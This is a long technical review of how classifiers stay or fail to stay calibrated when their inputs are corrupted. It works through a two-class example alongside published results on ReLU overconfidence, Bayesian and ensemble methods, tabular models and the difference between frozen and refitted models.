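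Every exponential in the sum shrinks to zero as α grows, so the probability tends to 1.

The theorem requires that no two rows of V are identical, since two classes with the same row would keep a constant difference in score. It holds for almost any x, except in directions where two classes tie exactly. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixels have a maximum brightness. Numerical columns usually have no such maximum. The theorem does not require the prediction to be right, and the top class may change several times before the input reaches its last region.

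The theorem also doesn't give the factor at which confidence becomes extreme. Hein and colleagues measured it on images of random noise, as the smallest factor that gave 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8.1 and 28.1 for three networks trained on colour images. Three of the four medians are far above 1.8, but ordinary test inputs may need less scaling than noise images because they often have high confidence to begin with.

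Temperature scaling does not remove the problem. With all scores divided by a fixed number T, α just has to be T times as large to have the same effect. In the two-class example, T = 1.8 would correct the probabilities at s = 0.8 exactly, but it would make the model underconfident on clean data.

A real fault is more likely to affect one feature than all of them. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extended the result to a single feature that grows while the others stay fixed. Confidence still tends to 1, provided that V has no zero entries in the last region and that the scaled feature has a different weight for every class. In that region, the feature's weights alone determine the predicted class, even if the other features strongly favor another class. Accuracy can therefore fall sharply as confidence rises, which could not happen in the one-feature example.

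### What a distribution over the weights changes

An ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight. A Bayesian treatment replaces it with a probability distribution, to reflect how precisely the training data determine the weight, and averages the predictions over that distribution. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed networks with two classes and normally distributed weights. A standard approximation gives class +1 the log-odds

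$$z(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\,v(x)}},$$

where f(x) is the log-odds at the mean weights and v(x) is the variance that the uncertain weights add. As the input grows by a factor α, f grows like α and v like α². The square root therefore grows like α too, and the ratio levels off at a constant, so confidence stays below 1. The same holds when only the last layer has uncertain weights, which makes the method cheap to add to a trained network.

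z always has the same sign as f, so the predicted classes and the accuracy do not change. The limiting confidence can also be far from 0.5. In the two-class example, 100 training rows would give the slope of 4.444 a standard error of about 0.94. The limiting log-odds are then 4.444/(0.94 × √(π/8)) ≈ 7.6, which is a confidence of 0.9995. More training data would bring the limit even closer to 1 by reducing the uncertainty about the slope. This uncertainty is about the slope that fits the clean data, so errors in the test inputs do not increase it.

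The experimental results look much better than this calculation. On noise images multiplied by 100, four ordinary two-class networks had mean confidences of 98.8% to 100%, and adding uncertainty to the last layer lowered these to between 50.6% and 67.5%. But Kristiadi and colleagues tuned the amount of weight uncertainty partly by rewarding low confidence on unscaled noise of the same kind, so the test was not fully independent of the tuning. Confidence on the ordinary test images also fell by 19 to 28 percentage points, while accuracy did not change. With ten classes of handwritten digits, the last-layer version still had 99.9% confidence on noise multiplied by 2,000, while a version with uncertainty in every layer had 55.6%.

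In a second paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), the same three researchers corrected the limiting confidence by adding a random function whose variance is negligible near the training data and grows like α³ far from it. The denominator of z then grows like α to the power 1.5, faster than f, so confidence approaches an even split between the classes.

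### Trees, Gaussian processes and ensembles

A decision tree compares each feature with fixed cut-offs, so every value beyond the last cut-off gets the same prediction. In the two-class example, a tree with cut-offs at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 can never be more than 97.9% confident, because that is the share of clean rows above 0.5 that belong to class +1. Multiplying x by 1.8 moves more rows beyond the outer cut-offs and raises mean confidence from 0.909 to 0.942, nearly as much as in the original model. The two models differ more at large factors, where the tree's log loss levels off at about 0.37 while the original model's grows without limit.

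A *Gaussian process* predicts from the training points near the input, using a kernel that defines how similar two inputs are. With the common *radial basis* kernel, similarity falls with distance d as exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is a length fitted to the data. At d = 3ℓ, it is about 0.01. Far from all training points, the data have almost no effect on the prediction, which returns to the model's starting assumption, usually 0.5 for two classes. Hein and colleagues proved a similar result for networks built from radial basis functions.

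A *deep ensemble* averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts. If the members are ReLU networks, each one becomes certain of some class as the input grows. The ensemble's probability for a class then tends to the share of members that choose it, which is 1 if they all agree and 0.6 if three of five do. Ulmer and Cinà proved that common uncertainty scores for ensembles, including the variance between members, also settle at fixed values as the input grows. Only disagreement between members can therefore keep the ensemble from becoming certain, and members trained on the same data often extrapolate in the same way.

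| Model of the two-class example | Confidence as the factor grows without limit |
|---|---|
| Original model | 1 |
| Same model with an uncertain slope, 100 training rows | 0.9995 |
| Ensemble whose members all learn a positive slope | 1 |
| Tree with cut-offs at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 | 0.979 |
| Gaussian process, radial basis kernel | 0.5 |

None of these limits equals 0.909, the accuracy that the stretched values still allow. A Gaussian process that keeps predicting the right sign ends up underconfident by 0.41, a much larger error than the original model's 0.09. Under the pounds error, however, accuracy really is 0.50, and a confidence of 0.5 is exactly right. Whether a model should become uncertain far from its training data depends on the fault that sent the input there. (Van der Lende and colleagues found deep ensembles more robust than deep Gaussian processes, but over all five corruptions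 together, so their result does not settle which copes better with rescaling.)

### The intensive-care experiments

Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020) ran the first large rescaling tests on tabular data in *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*. They used 714 features from hospital records to predict deaths in intensive care. For each of 30 randomly chosen features, they multiplied that feature alone by 10 or by 1,000 across the test set. An ensemble of five networks became more certain on average. A variational autoencoder, a separate network that reconstructs each record and uses the reconstruction error to measure novelty, flagged the rescaled records.

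In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) extended the test to more models and larger factors. They used 21,139 intensive-care stays from a Boston hospital (the MIMIC-III dataset) and 38,072 from hospitals across the United States (eICU). The models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data, summarised in 588 standardised features. About 13% of the patients in each dataset died.

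For each model, the researchers multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 in every test record and compared the model's uncertainty on the rescaled and original records. They repeated this for 100 features at each factor. They measured the chance that a rescaled record has higher uncertainty than an original one, so 0.5 is chance level. For most models, this measure began to fall as the factor grew and ended far below 0.5, which means the models became more certain as the values became more implausible. This happened with plain and recalibrated networks, logistic regression, ordinary and bootstrapped ensembles, and dropout networks, which average over randomly switched-off units.

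Four methods did not follow the trend. Two, an autoencoder and probabilistic principal component analysis, only model what records normally look like and do not predict deaths. The third, Bayes-by-Backprop, learns a distribution for every weight. It scored only 0.63 for ranking patients by risk on the Boston data, against 0.85 for a plain network, and Ulmer and colleagues attribute its apparent success to underfitting. The fourth, an *anchored* ensemble, pulls each member towards a different random starting point, which keeps the members diverse. It scored 0.84, almost as high as the plain network. The team also tried Gaussian processes, but could not fit them to data of this size.

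These experiments measured novelty detection, not how often the models were right about the damaged records, so they cannot show whether the extra confidence was misplaced. Meijerink and colleagues point out that it could be reasonable. If a model has learned that risk rises with body temperature, a recorded temperature of 100 °C should give a very high risk, even though no one has ever had that temperature. This reasoning holds only if the extreme value is real, and the model cannot distinguish a real extreme from a typing error.

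The size of the effect is also hard to transfer to other data. The order of the researchers' description suggests that they multiplied the values after standardising them. If so, each fault stretched the values around the mean without the shift that a unit error causes. Missing measurements, which they had replaced with the mean, would have stayed at zero whatever the factor.

### Newer tabular models

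Those experiments used small networks typical of 2020. Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN have since become strong competitors, but there is little direct evidence on how they respond to rescaling. *TabTune* (2025), which presents a software library for these models, describes their behaviour under shift and noise as "not yet fully characterized".

TabPFN v2 normalises its inputs internally, according to *Model-Aware Data Cleaning for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), but whether this protects it from changed units depends on which rows are affected. If the labelled context rows and the new rows are both in pounds, normalisation cancels the change completely. If the context is in kilograms and only the new rows are in pounds, normalising with the context's mean and standard deviation leaves the whole error in place. Computing them from all rows together does not help, because it rescales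 both groups alike and leaves the new rows 5.6 context standard deviations too high. Normalising the new rows by themselves would remove the error, but also any real difference between the two groups of patients.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) comes closest to a test. It compares TabPFN with XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, on 49 classification datasets after distortions that stretch values unevenly but keep their order.

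| Distortion | TabPFN score | XGBoost score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.854 | 0.828 |
| Cube of each value | 0.848 | 0.828 |
| Softened exponential | 0.810 | 0.796 |
| Rank instead of value | 0.756 | 0.737 |

Trees use only the order of values, so a distortion applied identically to training and test rows should leave XGBoost's score almost unchanged. The score barely changed with the cube, which suggests that the model was refitted for this comparison. The drops in the last two rows suggest that training and test rows were no longer on the same scale, or that the distortion merged distinct values. TabPFN lost slightly more than XGBoost under all three distortions but stayed ahead on average. These scores do not measure calibration.

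*TabularMath* (2026) tests extrapolation on tables built from arithmetic problems, with some test targets beyond the range of the training data. On those targets, TabPFN v2.5 followed the trend, with a median R² of 0.76, whereas tree ensembles could not predict above the training maximum. Following the trend helps when an input is truly extreme, but if the input is only in the wrong unit, it would shift the prediction even though the target has not changed.

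Wide prediction intervals could compensate for that. *TabPFN* (2025), a statistical study of the model, compared its 95% intervals with those of Gaussian process regression on inputs up to 4.5, after training on inputs between −1 and 1. The Gaussian process covered fewer than 72% of the true values for a linear function and fewer than 9% for a quadratic one, while TabPFN's coverage was markedly better. But the target in that experiment grew with the input, whereas rescaling a feature leaves the target unchanged, so a model whose predictions return to the average, such as a Gaussian process with a radial basis kernel, might well perform better in a rescaling test.

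## Which models stayed calibrated in experiments

People usually have to choose a model before they know which faults its input data will have, so they want to know which kinds of model stay calibrated in general. Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison in 2019, with seven methods, and most later work follows its design.

### Seven methods on images and advertisements

The baseline is a plain neural network. Temperature scaling divides that network's raw scores by a number T, which the researchers chose to minimize log loss on clean validation data. A T above 1 lowers every confidence and a T below 1 raises it, without changing the predicted classes. Dropout averages over many passes with random units switched off. The deep ensemble combines ten networks. *Stochastic variational inference* (SVI) learns a probability distribution for every weight. The last two methods apply dropout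 or SVI to the final layer only, which takes less computation.

Ovadia and colleagues tested these on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Sixteen corruptions at five levels gave 80 damaged versions of each test set. In a third test, the task was to predict whether a user had clicked, using 37 million advertising records with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features each. The researchers replaced each categorical value with a random one at a fixed probability, up to very high rates, and left the numerical features unchanged.

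The table gives the median and upper quartile of ECE over the damaged versions, and the median Brier score. These Brier scores are not divided by the number of classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE | ImageNet ECE | Ads ECE | CIFAR-10 Brier | ImageNet Brier | Ads Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 | 0.425 | 0.733 | 0.385 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 | 0.392 | 0.726 | 0.391 |
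| Dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.085 / 0.116 | 0.349 | 0.754 | 0.373 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 | 0.299 | 0.667 | 0.366 |

Temperature scaling calibrated well on clean images and under mild corruption, but its ECE rose steeply as the corruption grew. The two-class example shows why. The model is already calibrated on clean data, so the fitted T is 1 and changes nothing. Noise at s = 0.8 would need T = 4.444/1.6 = 2.8, which can't be determined from the clean validation rows.

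On the advertising data, temperature scaling did worse than no adjustment. If the unadjusted network was overconfident on the corrupted records, a temperature T above 1 should have helped, so the fitted T was probably below 1. That would mean the network was slightly underconfident on clean records, and scaling raised its confidence, making its overconfidence on corrupted records worse.

Ensembles did best overall. On CIFAR-10, dropout had about the same median ECE as the ensembles, but the ensembles did better on the more damaging corruptions. On ImageNet, dropout had the second-lowest ECE of the four methods but the worst Brier score, so its probabilities were fairly well calibrated but less informative.

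The advertising results are less clear. Ensembles had the best Brier score at most levels, but dropout overtook them once more than 60% of the values were replaced. Dropout also had the lowest ECE, with ensembles in the middle. Yet the reliability term of the Brier score, which also measures calibration, was better for ensembles at most levels, possibly because it squares the errors, so a few large errors count for more than they do in ECE.

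The ranking at high replacement rates matters little, because by then none of the models was worth using. About a quarter of the records were clicks, so always predicting a 25% chance of a click would give a Brier score of 0.375 and a log loss of 0.562. Ensembles and dropout both did worse at the upper quartile, with Brier scores of 0.395 and 0.393 and log losses of 0.608 and 0.624, respectively. The plain network's log loss was already 0.788 at the median, worse than the 0.693 from always predicting 50%.

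SVI's results were the most erratic. On handwritten digits, it had the lowest accuracy on clean images but by far the best Brier score when the images were strongly rotated or shifted sideways. Ovadia and colleagues could not get it to work well on larger problems. The two last-layer methods needed little extra compute, but they were usually hardly better than the plain network and sometimes worse.

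### Why averaging networks helps

The advantage of ensembles over single networks does not seem to come from their larger number of parameters. When Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single network, neither accuracy nor calibration improved at medium to high severity. Ensembles of five networks achieved most of the gain, and larger ones improved slightly more.

Disagreement between the members is a better explanation, and an extreme version of the two-class example shows how it works. Suppose many sensors measure the same x, and each member of a large ensemble has learned to use a different one. On clean data all the sensors give the same reading, so the ensemble gives the same probabilities as any one member. The table shows what happens with noise at s = 0.8.

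| Predictor | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 0.788 | 0.912 | 0.12 |
| Large ensemble, separate error in each sensor | 0.909 | 0.79 | −0.12 |
| Large ensemble, same error in every sensor | 0.788 | 0.912 | 0.12 |

When the ensemble's members make separate errors, they disagree about many rows. Averaging their predictions cancels the errors and restores accuracy, but it also pulls the probabilities towards 0.5, in this case so far that the ensemble is underconfident. When the members share an error, they all make the same mistake with the same confidence, and the ensemble is no better than one network. Real members train on the same data and use overlapping features, so they should fall somewhere between these cases. An ensemble therefore protects best against corruptions that affect its members differently.

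Averaging well-calibrated models can also produce an underconfident ensemble. If the sensors were just as noisy during training, each member learns the correct slope of 1.6 and is perfectly calibrated, with accuracy and mean confidence both at 0.788. The large ensemble has an accuracy of 0.909 but a mean confidence of only about 0.72.

This may account for some of the conflicting findings on ensembles. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which ensembles were not necessarily better calibrated than their members. In the paper's own experiments, which covered 420 models and eight image tasks with natural shifts such as a change of hospital scanner, ensembling improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data. Ensembles of *foundation models* (networks pretrained on very large, general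 datasets) fine-tuned for each task gave the best results.

Roschewitz and colleagues also found that calibrating each member before averaging gives better calibration under shift than calibrating the finished ensemble. As in the sensor example, this may be because averaging calibrated members leaves the ensemble underconfident, which offsets some of the overconfidence that a shift brings. It also makes calibration worse on clean data, a trade-off they often saw when a method improved calibration under shift.

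The same trade-off appears if the two-class model halves its log-odds. Its mean confidence on clean data is then 0.82, which is 0.09 too low. Under noise at s = 0.8, its confidence gap is 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the model whose confidence was exactly right on clean data. A method can therefore look robust in a corruption test just because it was underconfident on clean data. The signed confidence gap on clean data shows whether this happened.

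### Deep Gaussian processes on numerical tables

Van der Lende and colleagues compared ensembles with two Bayesian methods under the five corruptions. A *deep Gaussian process* stacks Gaussian processes in layers, each taking the previous layer's output as input. Its predictions have no exact formula, so in this study it averages over ten random samples. A *deep sigma point process* replaces the random samples with a small set of points, here eight, whose positions and weights it learns in training. For regression, its prediction is a weighted mixture of eight normal distributions. Its training also directly rewards assigning high probability to the observed targets, which means a low log loss.

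These are the results on clean data. The calibration error is the coverage error for proteins and ECE for seizures.

| Model | Protein: mean absolute error | Protein: calibration error | Protein: log loss | Seizure: accuracy | Seizure: calibration error | Seizure: log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Gaussian process | 3.425 | 0.132 | 3.412 | 0.912 | 0.054 | 0.258 |
| Deep sigma point process | 4.016 | 0.026 | 2.985 | 0.969 | 0.035 | 0.091 |
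| Deep ensemble | 5.525 | 0.112 | 3.387 | 0.976 | 0.040 | 0.073 |

On the protein data, the ensemble's calibration error stayed near 0.11 at every severity. Both Gaussian-process methods got worse, but the sigma point process's error started so low that it was still the smallest at most severities. On the seizure data, all three methods kept a low ECE. The sigma point process usually had the lowest median ECE, though its results varied more at high severity and its accuracy dropped more sharply. The ensemble was the most accurate throughout.

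Van der Lende and colleagues draw different conclusions from these results in their abstract and their conclusion. In the abstract, they credit ensembles with "superior robustness in both performance and calibration" and describe the Gaussian-process methods as vulnerable. In the conclusion, they write that sigma point processes often beat ensembles on calibration, are highly reliable under moderate shifts, and are promising for trustworthy AI. Both can be defended on the protein data, since the ensemble's calibration changed least and the sigma point process had the lowest calibration error. For a user who wants intervals with the right coverage, the size of the error matters more than its stability, because an error that stays at 0.11 is still larger than one that rises from 0.03 to 0.08.

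### When stability means that a model ignores its inputs

The ensemble may have kept its coverage on the protein data only because it hardly uses its inputs. Its error on clean data was 5.5, against 3.4 for the best model, and van der Lende and colleagues describe that error as stable under corruption too. Masking at s = 0.8 erases about seven of a protein's nine values, which should noticeably increase the error of a model that had learned much from them.

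The study gives only the range of the targets, 0 to 21 ångströms, and not how they are spread, so we can't tell whether the ensemble's error of 5.5 is close to that of a constant prediction. If the targets were spread evenly, always predicting 10.5 would give a mean absolute error of 5.25, lower than the ensemble's. The true distribution may be quite different, so this comparison is only suggestive.

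A forecast that spreads its probability evenly over 0 to 21 has a density of 1/21 at every possible target, so its log loss is ln 21 = 3.04 for every row, however the targets are distributed. This forecast ignores all nine features, yet it beats both the ensemble, which scored 3.387, and the deep Gaussian process. The Gaussian process made the most accurate predictions of the three, so a poor log loss does not prove that a model ignores its inputs. It was overconfident at nearly every level, which is enough to explain its score. The ensemble was mostly underconfident and also inaccurate.

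Other neural networks have done better on the same data. *Intrinsic uncertainties and where to find them* (2021) reports root-mean-square errors of 5.07 and 5.14 for two versions of a network. Mean absolute error cannot exceed root-mean-square error, so these networks had mean absolute errors of about 5.1 at most. An average of nine networks should not do worse. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may be the cause. Automatic tuning set it to 0.025 for the protein ensemble, 25 times the value for the seizure ensemble. Steps that are too large can leave ReLU units outputting zero for every input, and a network with enough such units gives nearly the same answer for every row.

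This doesn't prove that the ensemble's predictions were close to constant. A simple check would be to set all nine features to zero for every protein and see whether the error rises above 5.5. Until someone does this, the protein results are weak evidence of whether ensembles are robust. The seizure results are better evidence, because an ensemble with an accuracy of 0.976 and a log loss of 0.073 is clearly using its inputs.

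Ovadia and colleagues' advertising results contain a much clearer case. Their SVI model had a Brier score of 0.512, a log loss of 7.479 and an ECE of 0.254, and each figure was the same at the lower quartile, median and upper quartile, regardless of the amount of replacement. These scores are consistent with a model that predicts almost no chance of a click for every record. If 25.6% of the records were clicks, such a model would have a Brier score of 2 × 0.256 = 0.512. A plot of its ECE against severity would be flat, but its scores are so bad that nobody would mistake it for a robust model. The protein ensemble is harder to judge because its calibration error was moderate and lower than that of one competitor.

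### What pooling hides

Van der Lende and colleagues, like Ovadia and colleagues, combine ECE values from different corruptions in their box plots, so the plots don't show which corruption produced an error or whether the model was overconfident or underconfident. An ECE of 0.10 could come from overconfidence under permutation or underconfidence under masking, which need opposite corrections.

Pooling the predictions before calculating ECE is worse, because opposite errors can cancel. The nine-sensor model from the section on masking was underconfident by 0.19 when masking erased 80% of its values, and overconfident by 0.31 when permutation took all of them from a single donor row. In a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of row, accuracy is 0.71 and mean confidence is 0.77, so the pooled gap is only 0.06.

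In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022), Yu, Bates and colleagues found this effect on ImageNet-C. They treated each of the 15 corruptions at each of the five levels as a separate domain and added the clean images as a 76th. They then fitted a single temperature for a standard image network to the pooled data. Confidence matched accuracy closely on the pooled images but not on a single domain such as Gaussian noise at level 5, and ECE on individual domains was generally much higher than the pooled result suggested. This is to be expected, because a single temperature is too low for the severe corruptions and too high for the mild ones, and the errors offset each other in the pool.

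For that network, the single temperature lowered the average ECE over separate domains from 7.4% to 5.8%. For another of the four networks Yu and colleagues tested, it raised the average from 6.9% to 7.0%. When they fitted a separate temperature to each domain, calibration within the domains was good, so the problem was using one temperature for all of them.

A hospital whose sensors mostly fail by going blank needs the result for masking, not the average of 76 domains. The signed confidence gap for each corruption would fit in one small table.

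### Results by severity in 2026

The most recent image results use CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 corruptions at five levels to the CIFAR-10 test images. In *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention*, Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of a transformer on clean images and tested them on the corrupted ones without retraining. Three versions treat attention, the step that combines information from different parts of the input, as a Gaussian process, so that it produces a variance as well as a value. These are the new methods, RFF-GPA and RFF-CGP, and an older, slower one, SGPA. Another version, SNGP, uses a Gaussian process only at the output.

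| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, level 5 | ECE, clean | ECE, level 3 | ECE, level 5 | Log loss, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.715 | 0.503 | 0.065 | 0.131 | 0.209 | 1.718 |
| SNGP | 0.727 | 0.508 | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.207 | 1.747 |
| SGPA | 0.665 | 0.441 | 0.025 | 0.104 | 0.161 | 1.770 |
| RFF-CGP | 0.737 | 0.490 | 0.066 | 0.128 | 0.197 | 1.714 |
| RFF-GPA | 0.759 | 0.514 | 0.046 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 1.613 |

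RFF-GPA did best on all three measures at level 5, though its lead over SGPA in ECE was far too small to be meaningful. SGPA's ranking depended heavily on the metric. It was the best calibrated on clean images and practically tied for first in ECE at level 5, but it had the lowest accuracy and the worst log loss of the five models. Mahfoozi and colleagues warn that a model can appear well calibrated by becoming uncertain about everything.

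ECE also allows a rough estimate of how far confidence fell. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, the ordinary transformer's confidence fell from 0.78 to 0.71, about a third as much as its accuracy, which fell by 21 points. RFF-GPA was the best model in the table, but its confidence fell from about 0.81 to 0.67, only about half as much as it should have given a 25-point drop in accuracy.

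The test on corrupted inputs did not include an ensemble, dropout or temperature scaling, although the comparison on clean inputs included dropout and temperature scaling. The corrupted test therefore cannot show whether the new methods would beat those that performed best in 2019.

In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) applied noise, missing values and permutation to four tabular datasets, on wines, beans, rice and proteins in bacteria. They tested whether the uncertainty of five kinds of model rises as explanations of their predictions become unstable, meaning that the ranking of the most important features changes. They measured uncertainty as disagreement between versions of a model, for example between the trees of a random forest. Uncertainty nearly always rose with instability under noise and missing values,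 but the relationship was weakest under permutation.

That fits the two-class example, where a permuted value looks like any other and confidence does not change. But the evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest. Each correlation ranks averages at only seven severities, so two quantities that both move steadily with severity correlate perfectly, however little they move. The permutation result may also be partly an artefact. The program permutes 1% to 25% of the features, and two of the datasets have only seven features. If it permutes whole columns, 1% and 10% of seven both round to zero or one column, and several of the severities would be the same test. Mikriukov and colleagues also did not measure calibration, so we can't tell from their results whether uncertainty rises enough.

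### Where the rankings agree

Across these experiments, calibration on clean data poorly predicts calibration under corruption, as results for temperature scaling in 2019 and SGPA in 2026 show. Methods that average complete networks usually rank at or near the top on images. Calibration tends to get worse as severity rises, whatever the method.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared up to 19 methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, ECE hardly changed under corruption, and two methods became better calibrated. This need not contradict the results of Ovadia and colleagues, because the ECE comparison used only the mildest of the five corruption levels. The two methods that improved may have been underconfident on clean images, so a fall in accuracy would have brought it closer to their confidence.

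The rankings depend heavily on the dataset. Mucsányi and colleagues ranked the methods on 13 tasks, including calibration, error ranking and novelty detection. On nine of these tasks, the rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less. Both datasets consist of photographs, so there is little reason to expect either ranking to hold for blood tests or gas sensors.

The results also depend on whether the metric measures calibration or how well a model ranks right answers above wrong ones. On clean ImageNet data, temperature scaling was much better calibrated than a plain network but no better at ranking. Under corruption, ranking on ImageNet stayed almost constant for nearly every method, even at level 5, where accuracy was below 25%. On CIFAR-10, ranking got worse along with accuracy. Corruption may therefore be a much smaller problem for a factory that only sends its least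 certain cases to an inspector than for one that relies on the probabilities themselves, but the factory would have to check this on its own data.

There is little evidence on how well ensembles and Bayesian methods stay calibrated on numerical tables. The advertising test corrupted only categorical columns, and the protein ensemble may not have learned much. On the seizure data, the remaining test, the ensemble kept the highest accuracy, but the sigma point process usually had a slightly lower ECE. The evidence that ensembles stay calibrated comes mainly from photographs, so it may not apply to numerical data.

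## What a test without retraining leaves undecided

Researchers who compare frozen models usually treat a fall in accuracy as a weakness of the model. They reason that the features changed while the labels stayed the same, so if accuracy fell, the model handled the change poorly. Van der Lende and colleagues, for example, write that their results "quantify robustness" to changes in the features because they do not retrain the models.

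That conclusion also requires that some other model could have done better. Corruption leaves the label in the file, but it may remove the information needed to work the label out. If a program erases the only informative feature, every model can only guess. In other cases the information is still there, but the rule that the model learned from clean data no longer extracts it. The drop in accuracy then reflects *misfit* between the rule and the corrupted data, and a different rule would do better. An experimenter can't tell lost information from misfit using the frozen model's accuracy alone, and also needs to know the best accuracy possible on the corrupted rows. That can come from a calculation or from a *refitted model*, one trained on data corrupted in the same way as the test data.

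### The best possible model for each corruption

In the two-class example, the best possible model has an exact formula. The table compares it with the frozen model at s = 0.8. Here p is the frozen model's probability for class +1.

| Corruption | Accuracy, frozen | Accuracy, refitted | Log loss, frozen | Log loss, refitted | Repair that restores calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.639 | 0.449 | Divide the log-odds by 2.78 |
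| Masking | 0.582 | 0.582 | 0.599 | 0.599 | None needed |
| Rescaling | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.261 | 0.221 | Divide the log-odds by 1.8 |
| Permutation | 0.582 | 0.582 | 1.643 | 0.678 | Replace p by 0.2p + 0.4 |
| Outliers | 0.582 | 0.84 | 3.96 | 0.36 | Refit the model |

For the first four corruptions, refitting does not improve accuracy. Noise lowers the model's accuracy by 12 percentage points and permutation lowers it by 33, but no other model could have avoided any of this loss, so it is not evidence that this model is fragile. Noise also raises log loss from 0.221 to 0.639, but a little under half of that rise is misfit, which the refitted model avoids. Under permutation, about two-thirds of the rise is misfit.

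Outliers are the exception. Each value has a 20% chance of staying where it is, a 40% chance of moving up by 3 and a 40% chance of moving down by 3. Each class therefore splits into three clusters, all with the original standard deviation of 0.6, and the clusters of the two classes alternate along the axis:

| Centre of cluster | −3.8 | −2.2 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
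| Class | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Share of that class | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |

The best rule predicts whichever class is denser at the observed value, so it switches its answer at −3, −1.32, 0, 1.32 and 3. (The switch is at 1.32 and not halfway between 0.8 and 2.2 because the cluster at 2.2 holds twice as many rows.) For class +1, this rule is right on 90.9% of the cluster at 3.8, 83.7% of the one at −2.2 and 71.7% of the one at 0.8. Weighted by size, that gives

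$$0.4 \times 0.909 + 0.4 \times 0.837 + 0.2 \times 0.717 = 0.842,$$

and by symmetry the figure for class −1 is the same. Of the frozen model's 33-point fall, 7 points are lost information and 26 are misfit.

Adjusting confidence alone cannot fix this. At x = 2.2 the frozen model gives class +1 a probability above 0.9999, but only 6% of the rows there belong to that class, compared with 97% at x = 3.8. Temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted class, so it cannot lower the probability at x = 2.2 below 0.5. The best single temperature, about 22, gives a log loss of 0.65, not much better than always predicting a probability of 0.5.

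The 26 points also depend on every error having exactly the same size, which is why the refitted model succeeds. If the errors came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 3, the mean squared displacement would be unchanged, but the clusters would merge. The best rule would again be to predict +1 for positive values, and the frozen and refitted models would both have an accuracy of 0.66. A large gain from refitting may therefore mean only that the model has learned the formula the experimenter used to corrupt the feature.

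The ties in the table also depend on symmetry between the classes. If only a fifth of the rows belong to class +1, permutation at s = 0.8 leaves so little evidence in each row that the best model always predicts −1 and is right 80% of the time. The frozen model still assigns some rows to class +1 and is right 74% of the time.

### Calibration and the unknown fault

When corruption removes information, a drop in accuracy may be unavoidable, but miscalibration never is, because a model can always predict the class frequencies. A gap between confidence and accuracy therefore always means that the model's probabilities don't fit the corrupted data, though better training on clean data would not necessarily have prevented it. The table gives the correct probability of class +1 when the model receives a value of 0.8, and the standard deviation of the whole corrupted column.

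| Corruption at s = 0.8 | Correct probability at a value of 0.8 | Standard deviation of the column |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Added noise | 0.78 | 1.28 |
| Masking | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Rescaling | 0.88 | 1.80 |
| Permutation | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Outliers | 0.86 | 2.86 |

A model that sees one row at a time must give the same answer for the value 0.8 in all six cases, and no single answer is right for all of them. To be calibrated under every corruption, the model would need information about which one had occurred. A batch of unlabelled rows can help identify the corruption, because four of the five change the column's standard deviation, but permutation can't be detected from a single column.

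### Is corruption a covariate shift?

Papers often describe corrupted inputs as a covariate shift, meaning that the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) assume this in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* when they build artificially corrupted sets of images. If the assumption held in the two-class example, every probability in the table above would be 0.97. Only masking gives that value, because zero happens to be a neutral fill-in value here.

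The description fits photographs better, because a slightly blurred picture of a cat is still obviously a cat and the probability of the label stays close to 1. The description stops fitting once the damage makes the object hard to recognise. A row of numbers may reach that point much sooner, because the label was often uncertain to begin with and any loss of information changes the label's probability.

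The mistake matters in practice because the usual remedy for covariate shift is to reweight labelled data. Each clean example is weighted by the density of its input in use divided by its density in training, so inputs that are more common in use than in training count for more. In the two-class example, the frozen model is already correct for clean data at every value of x, so temperature scaling would choose a temperature of 1, which corrects nothing, however the clean rows were reweighted. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) likewise argue in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* that sensing faults that preserve the label can still change the label's probability given the input, so reweighting is not generally enough.

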